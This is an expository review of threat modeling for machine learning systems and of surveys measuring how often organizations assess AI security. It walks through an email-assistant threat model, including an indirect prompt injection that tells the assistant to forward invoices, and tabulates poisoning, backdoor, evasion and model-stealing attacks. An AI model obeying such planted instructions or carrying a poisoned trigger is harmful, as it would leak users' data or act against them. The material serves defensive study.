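# Practitioner Studies of Threat Modeling and Security for Machine Learning in Industry

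## Threat modeling, machine learning attacks and how practitioners are studied

Threat modeling is the practice of examining a system's design, usually before release, to work out who might attack it, how, and what to do about it. It began with ordinary software. Machine learning systems, whose developers fit a model to data instead of writing out its rules, are vulnerable to the same attacks as ordinary software and to some that work only on models. Since 2020, researchers have interviewed and surveyed practitioners who build, run or secure these systems to learn whether anyone looks for such attacks before release.

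### How threat modeling works

A team begins threat modeling by writing down what the system does and what is worth protecting. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists credit card data, customer trust, machine learning models and their training data among the assets to protect.

Next the team draws the system, usually as a data flow diagram. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) lists four kinds of element in these diagrams: external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes (running code), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. The team also marks trust boundaries, where the two sides operate with different privileges, such as the line between the public internet and a company's network. Data that crosses a boundary may need checking before anything acts on it. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between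 10 and 150 elements.

The team then lists the threats. Microsoft's checklist for this step, STRIDE, has six categories: spoofing (claiming a false identity), tampering (changing data without permission), repudiation (doing something and then denying it), information disclosure (leaking data to people who should not have it), denial of service (crashing or overloading a system) and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The team considers which categories apply to each element of the diagram.

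Experts disagree somewhat about how much a checklist such as STRIDE can help. Microsoft warns that STRIDE does not replace "thinking like an attacker", which its guide treats as the most important and most difficult part of the work. Shostack, who ran the method at Microsoft, found that this advice meant nothing to many engineers, and compared it to telling security experts to think like a professional chef. The point matters more when the person doing the threat modeling is a data scientist with little security training.

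After listing the threats, the team ranks them, traditionally by multiplying each attack's impact by its likelihood. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* rejects this method for products with very many users, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day. It instead sets priority by impact and uses likelihood to choose the kind of response, with human review for rare but severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones.

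The last decision is how to respond to each threat. Shostack gives four options in order of preference: redesign the system to remove the threat, apply a standard defense such as an access control list, invent a new defense (with caution), or accept the risk under company policy. Someone then checks that the diagram still matches the finished code and that every threat has a response. The four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* describe the same steps more plainly: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job.

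The term "threat model" is ambiguous, which causes trouble in interviews. It can mean a finished analysis of a design or just a statement of which attackers one has in mind, and academic papers on machine learning attacks often use it in the second sense. An engineer who answers "yes, we have a threat model" may have spent two hours working through a diagram or may have only a rough idea of who the attackers are.

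### Its place in a secure development lifecycle

Threat modeling is normally part of a secure development lifecycle, a set of security practices for each stage of building software. Microsoft had written down a threat modeling method by 1999. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, trace the lifecycle to July 2001, when the CodeRed worm exploited a single-line error in the company's web server. In January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known security bugs. Siva Kumar and colleagues credit the lifecycle with a 45% drop in reported vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista. That comparison cannot separate the effect of threat modeling from other changes between the two products.

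The main argument for threat modeling at the design stage is that it saves effort. In *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) state that the earlier a team addresses security, the less effort it generally needs to reach the same level of protection. They list threat modeling among the ways to assess risk during design.

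In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues argued that the security development lifecycle had gaps for machine learning. For example, security staff had no shared catalogue of attacks on models like the one they used for attacks on networks. That gap has since narrowed. By 2025, NIST's guide to adversarial machine learning cited such a catalogue, MITRE ATLAS.

### An email assistant

Suppose a company builds an email assistant on a large language model (LLM), a model that produces text in response to text. The assistant reads incoming mail, summarizes it, drafts replies and can send them. Every month the company trains the model further on a sample of the mail the assistant has handled. A data flow diagram of this system has two external entities, the user and anyone who can send the user a message, and a trust boundary between those senders and the mailbox. Real systems are bigger. *Emerging Challenges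 in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) diagrams a small company's product that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. That diagram has 10 processes (three of them using an LLM), 7 data stores and 27 data flows.

Two of the threats to the assistant would exist even without a model in it, and security engineers have standard defenses against both. An attacker could steal a login token and pose as the user (spoofing), or a badly configured data store could let outsiders read saved mail (information disclosure).

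A third threat is prompt injection. A stranger sends a message containing an instruction to forward the user's invoices to another address. The assistant has to read the message to summarize it, and it may carry out the instruction. This can happen because a language model receives data and instructions in the same stream of text, whereas ordinary software treats a message as data. In STRIDE's terms this is elevation of privilege, since the stranger gains use of the assistant's right to send mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to attacks on models (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes this attack and a worm-like version in which the injected instruction is to send copies of the message to everyone in the address book.

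The monthly training creates a fourth threat, poisoning, which falls under tampering in STRIDE. Anyone who can send mail can add to the training data, so a patient fraudster could send many harmless-looking messages in the style of a planned scam until the model learns to summarize such messages as routine.

Prompt injection ranks above poisoning here because it takes one email and does its damage at once, while poisoning takes many emails and has no effect until the next round of training. For defenses, Microsoft suggests marking outside text as untrusted, giving the model only the permissions it needs, and asking a human to approve risky actions. Vassilev and colleagues caution that no current defense fully stops prompt injection, and that designers may do better to assume it will sometimes succeed. That favors Shostack's first option, redesign. If the part of the system that reads strangers'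 mail cannot send mail, an injected instruction to forward invoices fails even when the model follows it.

### Attacks on the model itself

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds, and of defenses against them. Researchers usually sort the attacks by what the attacker must control and what the attack harms. The table follows Vassilev and colleagues, except for the account of model stealing, which comes from *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022).

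| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker must control | What the attack harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alters training data so that the resulting model performs badly or behaves as the attacker wants | Part of the training data | Accuracy for everyone, or the answers on a few chosen cases |
| Backdoor | Trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears | Part of the training data, and later the input that carries the trigger | Answers on any input with the trigger |
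| Evasion | Alters an input to a trained model (making an "adversarial example") so that it gives a wrong output | The input | The answer on that input |
| Model stealing | Copies a model's function by querying it and learning from its answers | Only the queries | The owner's intellectual property |
| Membership inference | Works out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data | Only the queries, with the record in hand | The privacy of the person in the record |
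| Prompt injection | Places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it departs from what its developer or user intended | The prompt, or a document, web page or email that the model reads | Private data, correct answers, or the service itself |

Poisoning attacks date back to at least 2008, when researchers showed that an attacker could make a spam filter reject legitimate mail by sending spam that contained words from legitimate messages, which the filter then trained on. Backdoors are a form of poisoning that leaves the model working normally until a trigger appears in the input. In the first published example, BadNets (2017), researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class they chose. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

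An attacker can evade a model without knowing how it works. The attacker can send variations of an input and watch how the answers change, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real target, where they often succeed too.

Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. Training lowers a model's error on the examples it learns from, so an unusually low error on a record suggests that the record was among them. The simplest version of the attack guesses "member" if the error on the record is below the average error on the training examples. If the training data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership reveals a person's diagnosis.

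In direct prompt injection, the person typing the prompt is the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, as in the email example, a third party plants the instructions and the user is often the victim.

Researchers also distinguish attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send queries. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks more practical, and defend white-box analysis as a way to test a system against the worst case. People in this field argue about whether practitioners should care about the worst case.

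### How researchers study practitioners

Most of the evidence comes from semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher follows prepared questions but can pursue whatever comes up. These interviews can reveal things that a questionnaire would miss because nobody thought to ask about them. For example, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed two people at each of 28 organizations, the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security (at some smaller organizations these were the same person), and found that many of the security analysts believed popular machine learning libraries were already hardened against attacks. Interviewing both roles also lets researchers see where each expects somebody else to deal with the problem.

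Questionnaires let researchers count and compare answers, but the results depend on how the questions are asked. The same researchers read out a list of attacks and let each organization name only the one that would hurt it most. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as an altered road sign, although the idea had resonated with the people they interviewed. Limiting each organization to one choice left its lower priorities unrecorded. Rating scales avoid that problem. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had seven developers use a six-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about the usefulness of three threat modeling methods, and added open questions about what would have to change before they adopted one. Such answers record opinions about a method, which may differ from what people do with it later.

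Researchers can use drawing tasks to study a practitioner's mental model, which is their picture of how a system works and where someone could attack it. Bieringer and colleagues asked 15 practitioners at European start-ups to draw the steps of one of their own machine learning projects and mark where threats might enter. They then described particular attacks and asked the participants to mark the drawing again. One participant did this in a new color so that the threats he had identified unprompted stayed visible. Participants completed a questionnaire on their familiarity with specific attacks after the interview, because reading the attack names first could have suggested threats to them.

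The drawings revealed a misunderstanding that a tick-box form might well have recorded as knowledge. When shown the word "backdoor", one participant drew an arrow to the Python modules his project used. He was thinking of malicious code in a software library, which is a real danger but different from a trigger hidden in training data.

Researchers interpret transcripts and drawings by labeling each passage with codes such as "evasion" or "denies responsibility", and usually two of them do this separately to see whether they agree. Bieringer and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 for the interviews and 0.85 for the drawings, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These are good scores, but they show only that the researchers read the answers consistently, not that the answers describe what people really do at work.

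### Why practitioners might not look for attacks

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why practitioners assess the security of machine learning systems less than specialists think they should. The first is that practitioners have not heard of the attacks or do not know how to check for them, in which case training and better tools should change what they do. The second is that their organizations give them no reason to act, because no manager, customer or regulator asks for the work or sets aside time for it. In that case, even a well-informed engineer will leave it undone. The third is that academic research studies attacks that matter little to the people running real systems, so practitioners who ignore them are often making a sound judgment.

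Many authors accept more than one of these explanations, and a single remark can fit all of them. An engineer in the study by Bieringer and colleagues worked on a product that lets the public upload images. He knew that people might try to abuse the feature, but his company had not seen much of that yet, so "it's not really a concern, poisoning". He may not have known that poisoning can change a model's answers on a few chosen images without visibly lowering its overall accuracy, in which case not having seen it is weak evidence that it had not happened. He may have known this but never been asked to check. Or he may have been right, because no attacker had anything to gain.

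## How many organizations assess machine learning security before release

All three explanations assume that practitioners look for attacks less often than they should. The best-known evidence is a set of 2020 interviews in which 3 of 25 organizations said they secured their machine learning systems. Later surveys have produced figures as high as 64%. But the researchers asked different kinds of people different questions, and none of these figures comes from a question about threat modeling.

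### The 2020 interviews

Of the 28 organizations where Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff, 18 had more than 1,000 employees. By the researchers' count, 22 worked in fields where security is a serious concern, such as finance, healthcare, government and cybersecurity itself, and the other six included a publisher, a translation service and a food processor. (Their table of organization types adds up to 29, so they probably counted one organization twice.)

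All 28 organizations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only 3 said they currently secured their machine learning systems. Another 22 said they did not, and the remaining 3, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. Only 5 of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only 6, all large organizations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that the main worries were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

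The paper reports its main result in two ways. According to the introduction, 25 of 28 organizations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, but according to the findings section, 22 of 25 did. The authors do not explain the difference, but the introduction may add to the 22 the three government bodies that did not really answer. The percentages are nearly the same (89% and 88%), but 22 of 25 is the safer figure to quote because it leaves out organizations that gave no usable answer.

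A second, more important ambiguity is whether those 22 organizations lack the right tools, as the text describes, or don't secure their systems at all, as their "no" answers in the table indicate. A team with poor tools can still do some security work by hand, such as checking new training data for odd records. The paper also reports one answer per organization without explaining what happened when the developer and the security lead disagreed.

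Even so, the result looks low. The total would be 6 of 28 (21%) if all three government bodies that did not say were securing their systems, and 3 of 28 (11%) if none were. The choice of sample should also have raised the result, because the researchers chose organizations with fairly mature investments in machine learning, all of them knew the secure development lifecycle for ordinary software, and ten were cybersecurity companies. The study included no start-ups and few organizations outside the United States and Europe, so it describes established Western organizations. It covers a period shortly before 2020 or early in that year, well before most companies had a language model in any product.

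Most of these organizations also built their own models. Sixteen used toolkits such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, two wrote their systems from scratch, and the other ten relied on machine learning services from cloud providers. The later surveys cover many more organizations that simply buy AI products.

### The World Economic Forum's surveys

The World Economic Forum surveys executives and security leaders about cybersecurity each year. In its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), 37% of respondents said their organization had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", and 63% said it did not. The Forum collected these answers in September and October 2024. It received 409 responses from 57 countries and kept the 321 from people it judged qualified to answer.

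A year later the share had risen to 64%, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which used the same wording for the question. The 804 qualified respondents came from 92 countries and answered between late August and the start of October 2025. They included 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives. Academics, civil society and public-sector security leaders also took part.

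The 64% combines the 40% of respondents who said that their organization reviews AI tools periodically with the 24% who said that it reviews them once. Another 29% said no, and 7% did not know. The headline chart counts both of these groups as "no", for a total of 36%, and the text then describes roughly a third of organizations as lacking any process. The best estimate of the share without a process is 29% plus an unknown part of the 7%.

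"Periodically" is also an odd answer to a question about checks before deployment. A company that checks its AI tools every year, including tools its staff adopted without approval, could reasonably choose it. So the 40% may include organizations that review tools regularly but don't check new ones before they are used.

The rise from 37% to 64% may partly reflect a different mix of organizations. The two surveys did not follow the same organizations, and the second sample was two and a half times as large. In the first survey, 31% of small organizations had a process, compared with 46% of medium ones and 59% of large ones. If those three groups cover the whole sample, small organizations must have made up roughly 60% to 80% of it to produce an average of 37%. A larger share of large organizations in the second sample would have raised the average even if no organization had changed its practices.

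But a change in organization size cannot explain all of the increase. Even if every respondent in the second survey had come from a large organization, and large organizations had answered as they did in 2024, the result would have been 59%, not 64%. Other differences between the samples could have contributed, such as more respondents from companies with a dedicated security chief. The 2025 report also shows only yes and no for this question, whereas the 2026 report shows two kinds of yes. If respondents in 2024 saw only one yes option, some who had made one quick check may have hesitated to choose it.

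The published answers include no option for organizations that use no AI tools, so such an organization might have answered "no" in 2024 because it had nothing to assess. If it then bought an AI product in 2025 and put it through the same checks as any other software, its answer would have changed to "yes" without the organization becoming more careful. The number of organizations assessing AI tools would really have increased, but the figures would overstate the change in attitude.

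### Two British government surveys

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed ordinary businesses on the same subject and got lower figures. For its *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), interviewers telephoned businesses in January and February 2024 and asked for the person responsible for cybersecurity. They completed 350 interviews, 239 with businesses already using AI and 111 with businesses planning to. Most respondents were IT or operations managers, though some were office managers.

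The interviewers asked whether the organization had "specific cyber security practices or processes" in place "explicitly regarding the AI technology" it deployed. Of the 239 users, 40% said yes, 47% said no and 13% were unsure. The share saying yes was lower, at 31%, both for businesses with fewer than ten employees and for those that had bought AI off the shelf. Businesses that had built their AI in-house were no more likely than the rest to have such practices.

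DSIT then asked the 150 businesses that had practices, or intended to have them, what those practices were, which the World Economic Forum did not do. The most common answer, at 29%, was that the respondent did not know. Another 27% said "firewalls for AI", which could mean an ordinary network firewall or a filter on what goes into a model, and 19% said keeping personal data away from third parties. Smaller numbers mentioned an outside security provider, passwords, usage policies or insurance. The answer closest to an assessment was a data protection risk assessment, given by 5%, or about seven businesses.

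What the businesses were using helps explain these answers. They named ChatGPT most often (38% of users), and they most commonly adopted every type of AI in the survey by buying external software. Only 21% of those using machine learning had developed it themselves. A rule against pasting in customer records is a sensible precaution for a company whose staff use a chatbot to draft documents, but it has little to do with whether an engineer has considered poisoning or model stealing.

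DSIT asked about practices "explicitly" about AI, so it probably also missed some careful businesses that treat AI like any other software. One in ten of the businesses without such practices, or with no plans for them, said their general security practices already covered AI.

The more recent figure comes from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which is based on interviews with a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025, overlapping with the World Economic Forum's second survey. The results are weighted to represent all UK businesses except sole traders and those with no IT or online presence. About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had "practices or processes in place to manage the risks" of AI, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Charities gave similar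 answers, with 27% having such practices or processes.

The two DSIT figures cover different groups, so the drop from 40% to 24% in under two years does not show that security practices became less common. The 40% describes businesses already using AI, while the 24% also covers businesses that were only considering it, which have less reason to have practices in place. If every business with such practices in the later survey was already using AI, the share among AI users could be as high as about 35%, given that 21% of all businesses had adopted some AI tools.

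The businesses in the earlier sample were also unusually attentive to security. DSIT deliberately included more medium and large businesses and did not weight the results, and it warned that they do not represent businesses in general. Of the 350 businesses surveyed, 59% had carried out a risk assessment covering cybersecurity in the past year, compared with 29% in the representative breaches survey from 2023. Given that difference in ordinary security work, the gap between 40% and at most 35% for AI is not evidence of a decline.

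### Securing, assessing and threat modeling

| Source | Date of interviews or survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Published 2020 | 25 organizations, out of 28 interviewed | Securing machine learning systems | 12% |
| DSIT, AI survey | January to February 2024 | 239 UK businesses using AI | Security practices specific to AI | 40% |
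| World Economic Forum, 2025 report | September to October 2024 | 321 qualified respondents | A process to assess AI tools before deployment | 37% |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 report | August to October 2025 | 804 qualified respondents | The same | 64% |
| DSIT, breaches survey | August to December 2025 | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI, from a random sample of 2,112 | Practices to manage the risks of AI | 24% |

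An organization can truthfully say that it secures a machine learning system, has a process for assessing it, or threat-models it without doing the other two. For example, a company might want to use an email assistant like the one described earlier, which reads incoming mail and can send replies. Its assessment process might be a questionnaire that the purchasing department sends the vendor about encryption and where the data will be stored. Its IT staff might secure the assistant against some attacks by requiring strong passwords and restricting who can change the settings. Neither step requires anyone to diagram the flow of data and notice that strangers' messages reach a model with permission to send mail. Threat modeling should reveal that, along with the resulting danger of prompt injection.

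Conversely, a team may work through a full threat model and then accept the risks it finds, as Shostack's method allows. That team might well answer "no" if asked whether its system is secure.

The published surveys measure the first two claims imperfectly and do not measure the third. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention threat modeling. In their account, developers use it to judge how much damage an attack could do, and an independent red team then attacks the system to judge how likely the attack is. They name Facebook as the first company to start a red team for AI, but do not report how many of their 28 organizations did threat modeling or red teaming. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked about threat modeling by name in 2026, but the opinions of seven developers cannot show how common the practice is.

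The share of organizations with a process for assessing AI tools may serve as a rough upper limit on the share that threat-model the AI products they buy, since an organization without such a process is unlikely to threat-model them. The limit is less reliable for systems a company builds itself, because teams often do threat modeling on their own initiative. An engineer may spend two hours with a diagram before release at a company whose security chief would answer "no" to the World Economic Forum's question. It seems more common, however, for a company to have an assessment process but do no threat modeling, since having a process requires much less than examining a design.

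Even when a security assessment finds a problem, it may not change the company's decision. In an interview for the breaches survey, someone at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business described pointing out that a new customer database did not support multi-factor authentication, a basic protection against stolen passwords. The company adopted the database anyway. The database was not an AI tool, but a company could do the same with one and still truthfully report that it had assessed the software.

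A security audit does not always include a search for technical weaknesses, either. In the same survey, 18% of businesses had carried out a cybersecurity vulnerability audit in the past year. When DSIT asked what these audits covered, the most common elements were whether the business had a security strategy (77%), whether board members discussed security (65%) and whether security was part of the company's governance (62%). These checks can be useful, but they would not reveal a flaw in a particular system.

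Published summaries tend to blur the distinctions further. The survey asked whether organizations had a process, but the World Economic Forum's text reports the share "assessing the security of their AI tools". The 2025 report goes further and describes the 69% of small organizations without a process as lacking adequate safeguards. A small company might have good safeguards and no formal process, or a formal process that everyone ignores. The 37% and the 64% are best cited as the shares of organizations that reported having a process.

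### What has changed since 2020

The figures in the table measure different things, so the increase from 12% in 2020 to 64% in 2025 cannot be read as a trend. The 2020 figure covers protection against attacks on the model, in systems that organizations had mostly built themselves, whereas the 2025 figure covers checking tools of any origin for any kind of security problem. A company that checked a cloud service for weak passwords in 2020 could still have been among the 22 that said "no".

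Only the two World Economic Forum surveys can be compared like for like. The rise of 27 percentage points between them is too large to be due to chance, and a change in the size of the organizations cannot explain all of it. Among organizations with senior people who think about security, formal checks on AI tools probably became considerably more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The size of the increase is uncertain because the samples, and perhaps the answer options, changed.

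In the autumn of 2025, 64% of the World Economic Forum's respondents reported a process for assessing security before deployment, but only 24% of UK businesses with an interest in AI had any practices to manage its risks. The gap is more striking because a vague question about "practices" should be easier to say yes to than one about assessment before deployment. Most of the gap probably comes from who answered. In very small UK businesses, which make up most of the business population, the owner, chief executive or another senior manager was usually responsible for cybersecurity, and only 3% had someone in an IT role looking after it.

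Security work on other software follows the same pattern. Only 22% of UK businesses considered cybersecurity to a large extent when buying any new software, but 69% of large businesses (those with 250 or more employees) did. These figures are close to the 24% and 64% for AI, which suggests that much of the shortfall has nothing to do with machine learning, because small businesses do little security assessment of anything and large ones have procedures they can extend to AI tools. The special difficulty of attacks on models may explain the rest. For example, the 2020 sample included ten cybersecurity companies that knew how to secure ordinary software, but at least seven of them did not secure their models, since only three organizations in the sample did.

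The British figures may soon rise. If every business that planned in late 2025 to introduce practices within twelve months does so, the share with practices in place would rise from 24% to about 62% by the end of 2026. The plans may lead to less than that, because it is easy to tell an interviewer that a practice is planned. In the 2024 survey, nearly a third of the businesses that had AI security practices or intended to introduce them could not say what those practices were.

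## The view that practitioners lack the knowledge

A team cannot include an attack in its threat model if nobody on the team has heard of it. Researchers who favor the knowledge explanation think this happens often, because the people who build machine learning systems know a lot about making models accurate but little about how attackers exploit them.

### Skilled engineers who do not know the attacks

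The start-up practitioners whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed knew their own field well. Of the 14 who filled in the questionnaires, 9 had a PhD and 12 had taken lectures or seminars on machine learning. On average they answered 6.6 of 8 quiz questions about it correctly, where guessing would have produced 2.7. But only one of them claimed to be familiar with any attack on models, and that was evasion. The bar was high, since "familiar" meant being able to write down the mathematics, and most participants had at least heard of the common attacks. Still, 5 of the 15 people interviewed did not mention attacks on models until the interviewers raised them. (Bieringer and colleagues date the interviews to between April and July 2019, but they also write that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to hold the interviews online, so 2020 or 2021 is more likely.)

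Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, found similar gaps in a larger group. Between July and October 2020, 1,471 people opened their online survey and 94 finished it. After the researchers removed the students, 83 practitioners remained. Most worked in Europe, and more than half had one to three years of experience.

The 25 questions covered the participants' work and data, who was responsible for security at their workplace, how they had learned about it, and how European data protection law had changed their work. The questions centered on a list of 4 attacks and 14 defenses, which the researchers had compiled from a pilot study in which 41 people at AI companies and 32 students described threats and defenses in their own words. The attacks were poisoning, evasion, model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's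 outputs) and impersonation (getting a model to mistake one person or thing for another). Each came with a short explanation so that people who knew it by another name could recognize it.

Even with the explanations, 24% of the participants had never heard of any of the four attacks. For each attack, 10% to 20% said they had implemented something, which the questionnaire defined as a defense but the results section describes as carrying out the attack. Up to half had used familiar measures such as access control and data cleaning, but few had used adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them.

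Boenisch and colleagues also combined the answers into an awareness score. They used factor analysis to look for a hidden factor (here, awareness) that would explain why people who gave high answers on one item tended to give high answers on others. One factor explained 34% of the variation in the 18 items. The researchers dropped five items that were only weakly related to it and calculated each person's score from the other 13. They then rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. The median was 0.389, and a quarter of the participants scored below 0.173.

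The median score of 0.389 does not support the researchers' description of this awareness as relatively low, because the scale runs from the lowest participant to the highest. The median shows only that most people were nearer the bottom of the group than the top, and a group of experts with one outstanding member could have the same median. The 24% who knew none of the attacks are better evidence of low awareness. The true share in 2020 was probably higher, because the survey's introduction mentioned security and privacy, and people who finish such a survey without payment tend to be interested in the subject.

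The respondent quoted in the paper's title gave a reason for the remark: "mainly because they are research oriented rather than production oriented systems". Somebody whose models are never deployed may have little reason to secure them, so the remark is weaker evidence that practitioners lack the knowledge than it first appears.

### Confusing attacks on models with ordinary security

Some practitioners had heard of an attack but misunderstood how it works. Bieringer and colleagues' first main finding is that participants often mixed adversarial machine learning with ordinary security. A practitioner at a healthcare company thought membership inference would work "only if you break in" and log in to one of the company's computers. Another, in retail, thought a poisoner would "have to get through the Google cloud infrastructure". A second healthcare practitioner started talking about evasion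 but ended up talking about "which keys we use", meaning cryptographic keys or access tokens.

All three pictured an intruder getting past a barrier. But the attacks they were discussing can work through things the system lets ordinary users do, such as send queries or upload data. Someone who pictures an intruder will naturally conclude that good passwords are enough.

The defenses they described are consistent with this. Thirteen of the 15 participants mentioned some defense, and all 13 named an ordinary one such as encryption or passwords. Eight also had something in place that would hinder an attack on the model, but often for another reason. For example, one team fed cases its model was uncertain about back into the training data to make the model more accurate. Three participants had people checking data or results but didn't think of this as a defense. A team may later automate such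 a review to save money if it doesn't know that a human reviewer also makes poisoning harder.

Participants blurred how the attacks work, but they still distinguished attacks on machine learning from ordinary security threats to some extent. When the researchers labeled passages of the interviews, "model stealing" appeared together with "code breach" in six of the seven cases where "code breach" occurred, so participants may have worried about losing a model without thinking much about how. But "membership inference" and "data breach" appeared together only twice, although 11 participants mentioned data breaches and 3 mentioned membership inference. Participants also accepted that ordinary threats were real, whereas 7 of the 15 doubted that anyone had the motive or the ability to attack their models.

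Mixing the two can lead to bad defenses. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers about a newer version of this confusion in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into something like a search box, and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by marking for the database which part is the command and which part is data. Language models lack that separation, so a developer who assumes that prompt injection can be fixed the same way may trust a defense that does not work. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a paper on threat modeling for LLM-integrated applications, claims more broadly that ordinary software security practices are likely to overlook or mishandle threats specific to models.

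### Where practitioners learn about attacks

Boenisch and colleagues found no significant link between participants' level of education and their awareness scores, which suggests that universities may not teach much of this material. Only 30% of participants said they had learned about the security and privacy of machine learning at university, while 73% had learned through practice and 67% through self-study (multiple answers were allowed). Company size made no significant difference to the scores either. Scores were significantly correlated with years of experience in machine learning (0.36), and people who built their own models or tools scored higher than those who only applied existing libraries.

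These results suggest that practitioners learn the subject slowly on the job, as one would expect if nobody teaches it. The link with experience may also arise because more experienced practitioners have had more chances to implement things. Respondents marked each item on the list as "unfamiliar", "familiar" or "already implemented", so the score probably rises with what they have done as well as with what they know.

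A background in security might also help. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. They concluded that people with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on models, and that a background in machine learning made no such difference. This would fit the knowledge explanation very well, since an engineer could be excellent at machine learning without having learned to think about attackers.

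Their data do not support the conclusion. They measured concern by asking how relevant security is to machine learning, which is not quite the same as asking how concerned people are. If anything, people with some security education were less likely to answer "extremely relevant". One of the seven did, and the other six answered "moderately relevant". Of the five people without any security education, three answered "extremely relevant".

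The statistics are also wrong. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a pattern at least as unusual as the observed one if there were no real connection. This probability is the sum over every table of answers that is no more likely than the observed table. They calculated the probability of the observed table alone, which is always smaller than or equal to that sum. Calculated correctly, the test gives 0.07 for security education, 0.80 for security work experience and 0.73 for privacy education, none of which meets the usual threshold of 0.05. For privacy education they report 0.001, but their own formula gives 0.18. The survey also had only 12 participants, too few to show that a machine learning background makes no difference. A security background may well matter, but this survey is not evidence that it does.

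Much stronger evidence of missing expertise comes from the neighboring field of responsible AI, which covers fairness, explaining a model's decisions, privacy, security and related concerns. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In more than 120 of them, researchers found that practitioners, including people whose job was responsible AI, lacked expertise or training.

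The mistakes in these studies resemble those Bieringer and colleagues found. In one from 2020, data scientists trusted charts from model-interpretation tools without fully understanding them, then used the charts to explain away suspicious behavior. In another, from 2023, practitioners applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant. In a third, also from 2023 and closer to security, practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result and thus makes membership inference harder.

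Deng and colleagues separate awareness (recognizing that a problem exists and matters) from knowledge (having the skills to deal with it). Awareness has grown. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers often met developers who had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, but they have met far fewer since 2023. Knowledge has not kept up, and several recent studies suggest that generative AI has widened the gap, because its outputs vary so much that practitioners struggle to define a good one.

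Security has probably followed a similar path, though most of the reviewed studies concern other topics. If so, fewer than 24% of practitioners today would have heard of none of the four attacks in the 2020 survey, but many who recognize the names would not know how to check a system for them.

### Whether people who know more defend more

The knowledge explanation also depends on a link between knowing and acting, for which the evidence is thinner. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 65% of participants said that securing their models was important or very important, but the correlation between rated importance and awareness score was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, but the result suggests that telling practitioners security matters will not, by itself, get them to learn about it.

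In a few cases from the interviews, knowledge does seem to have shaped a design. A practitioner in computational linguistics said that his team could make little use of generated text because of what hostile users might do with it. Someone at a cybersecurity company said that the team knew the standard attacks very well when it designed its system, and relied on monitoring because no defense is perfect.

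The engineer whose company let the public upload images, and who was not worried about poisoning, did have some knowledge of attacks. He reported no training in security or in attacks on models, but he correctly explained that someone could steal a model by sending it 100,000 images, collecting the answers and training a copy. He also said that the company could put its models on Android phones but did not want anybody to steal them. Keeping a model off phones stops people from copying the file, but it does not prevent the attack he described, which works against any service that answers enough queries. The system may therefore still have been open to model stealing even though he knew about it.

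Other participants understood an attack but decided not to worry about it. One explained evasion accurately but said it was "not as high on my priority list". Self-assessed expertise also did not reliably indicate what participants knew. One who reported having completed lectures on adversarial machine learning seemed to think that poisoning was specific to neural networks, although it can affect many kinds of model.

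Learning about the attacks makes people worry. When the interviewers described them, 6 of the 15 participants said they felt unsure about the subject, including three who had not mentioned it before. After the interviews, some said they had become more aware, and many asked about defenses. Bieringer and colleagues did not check later whether any of them had changed anything.

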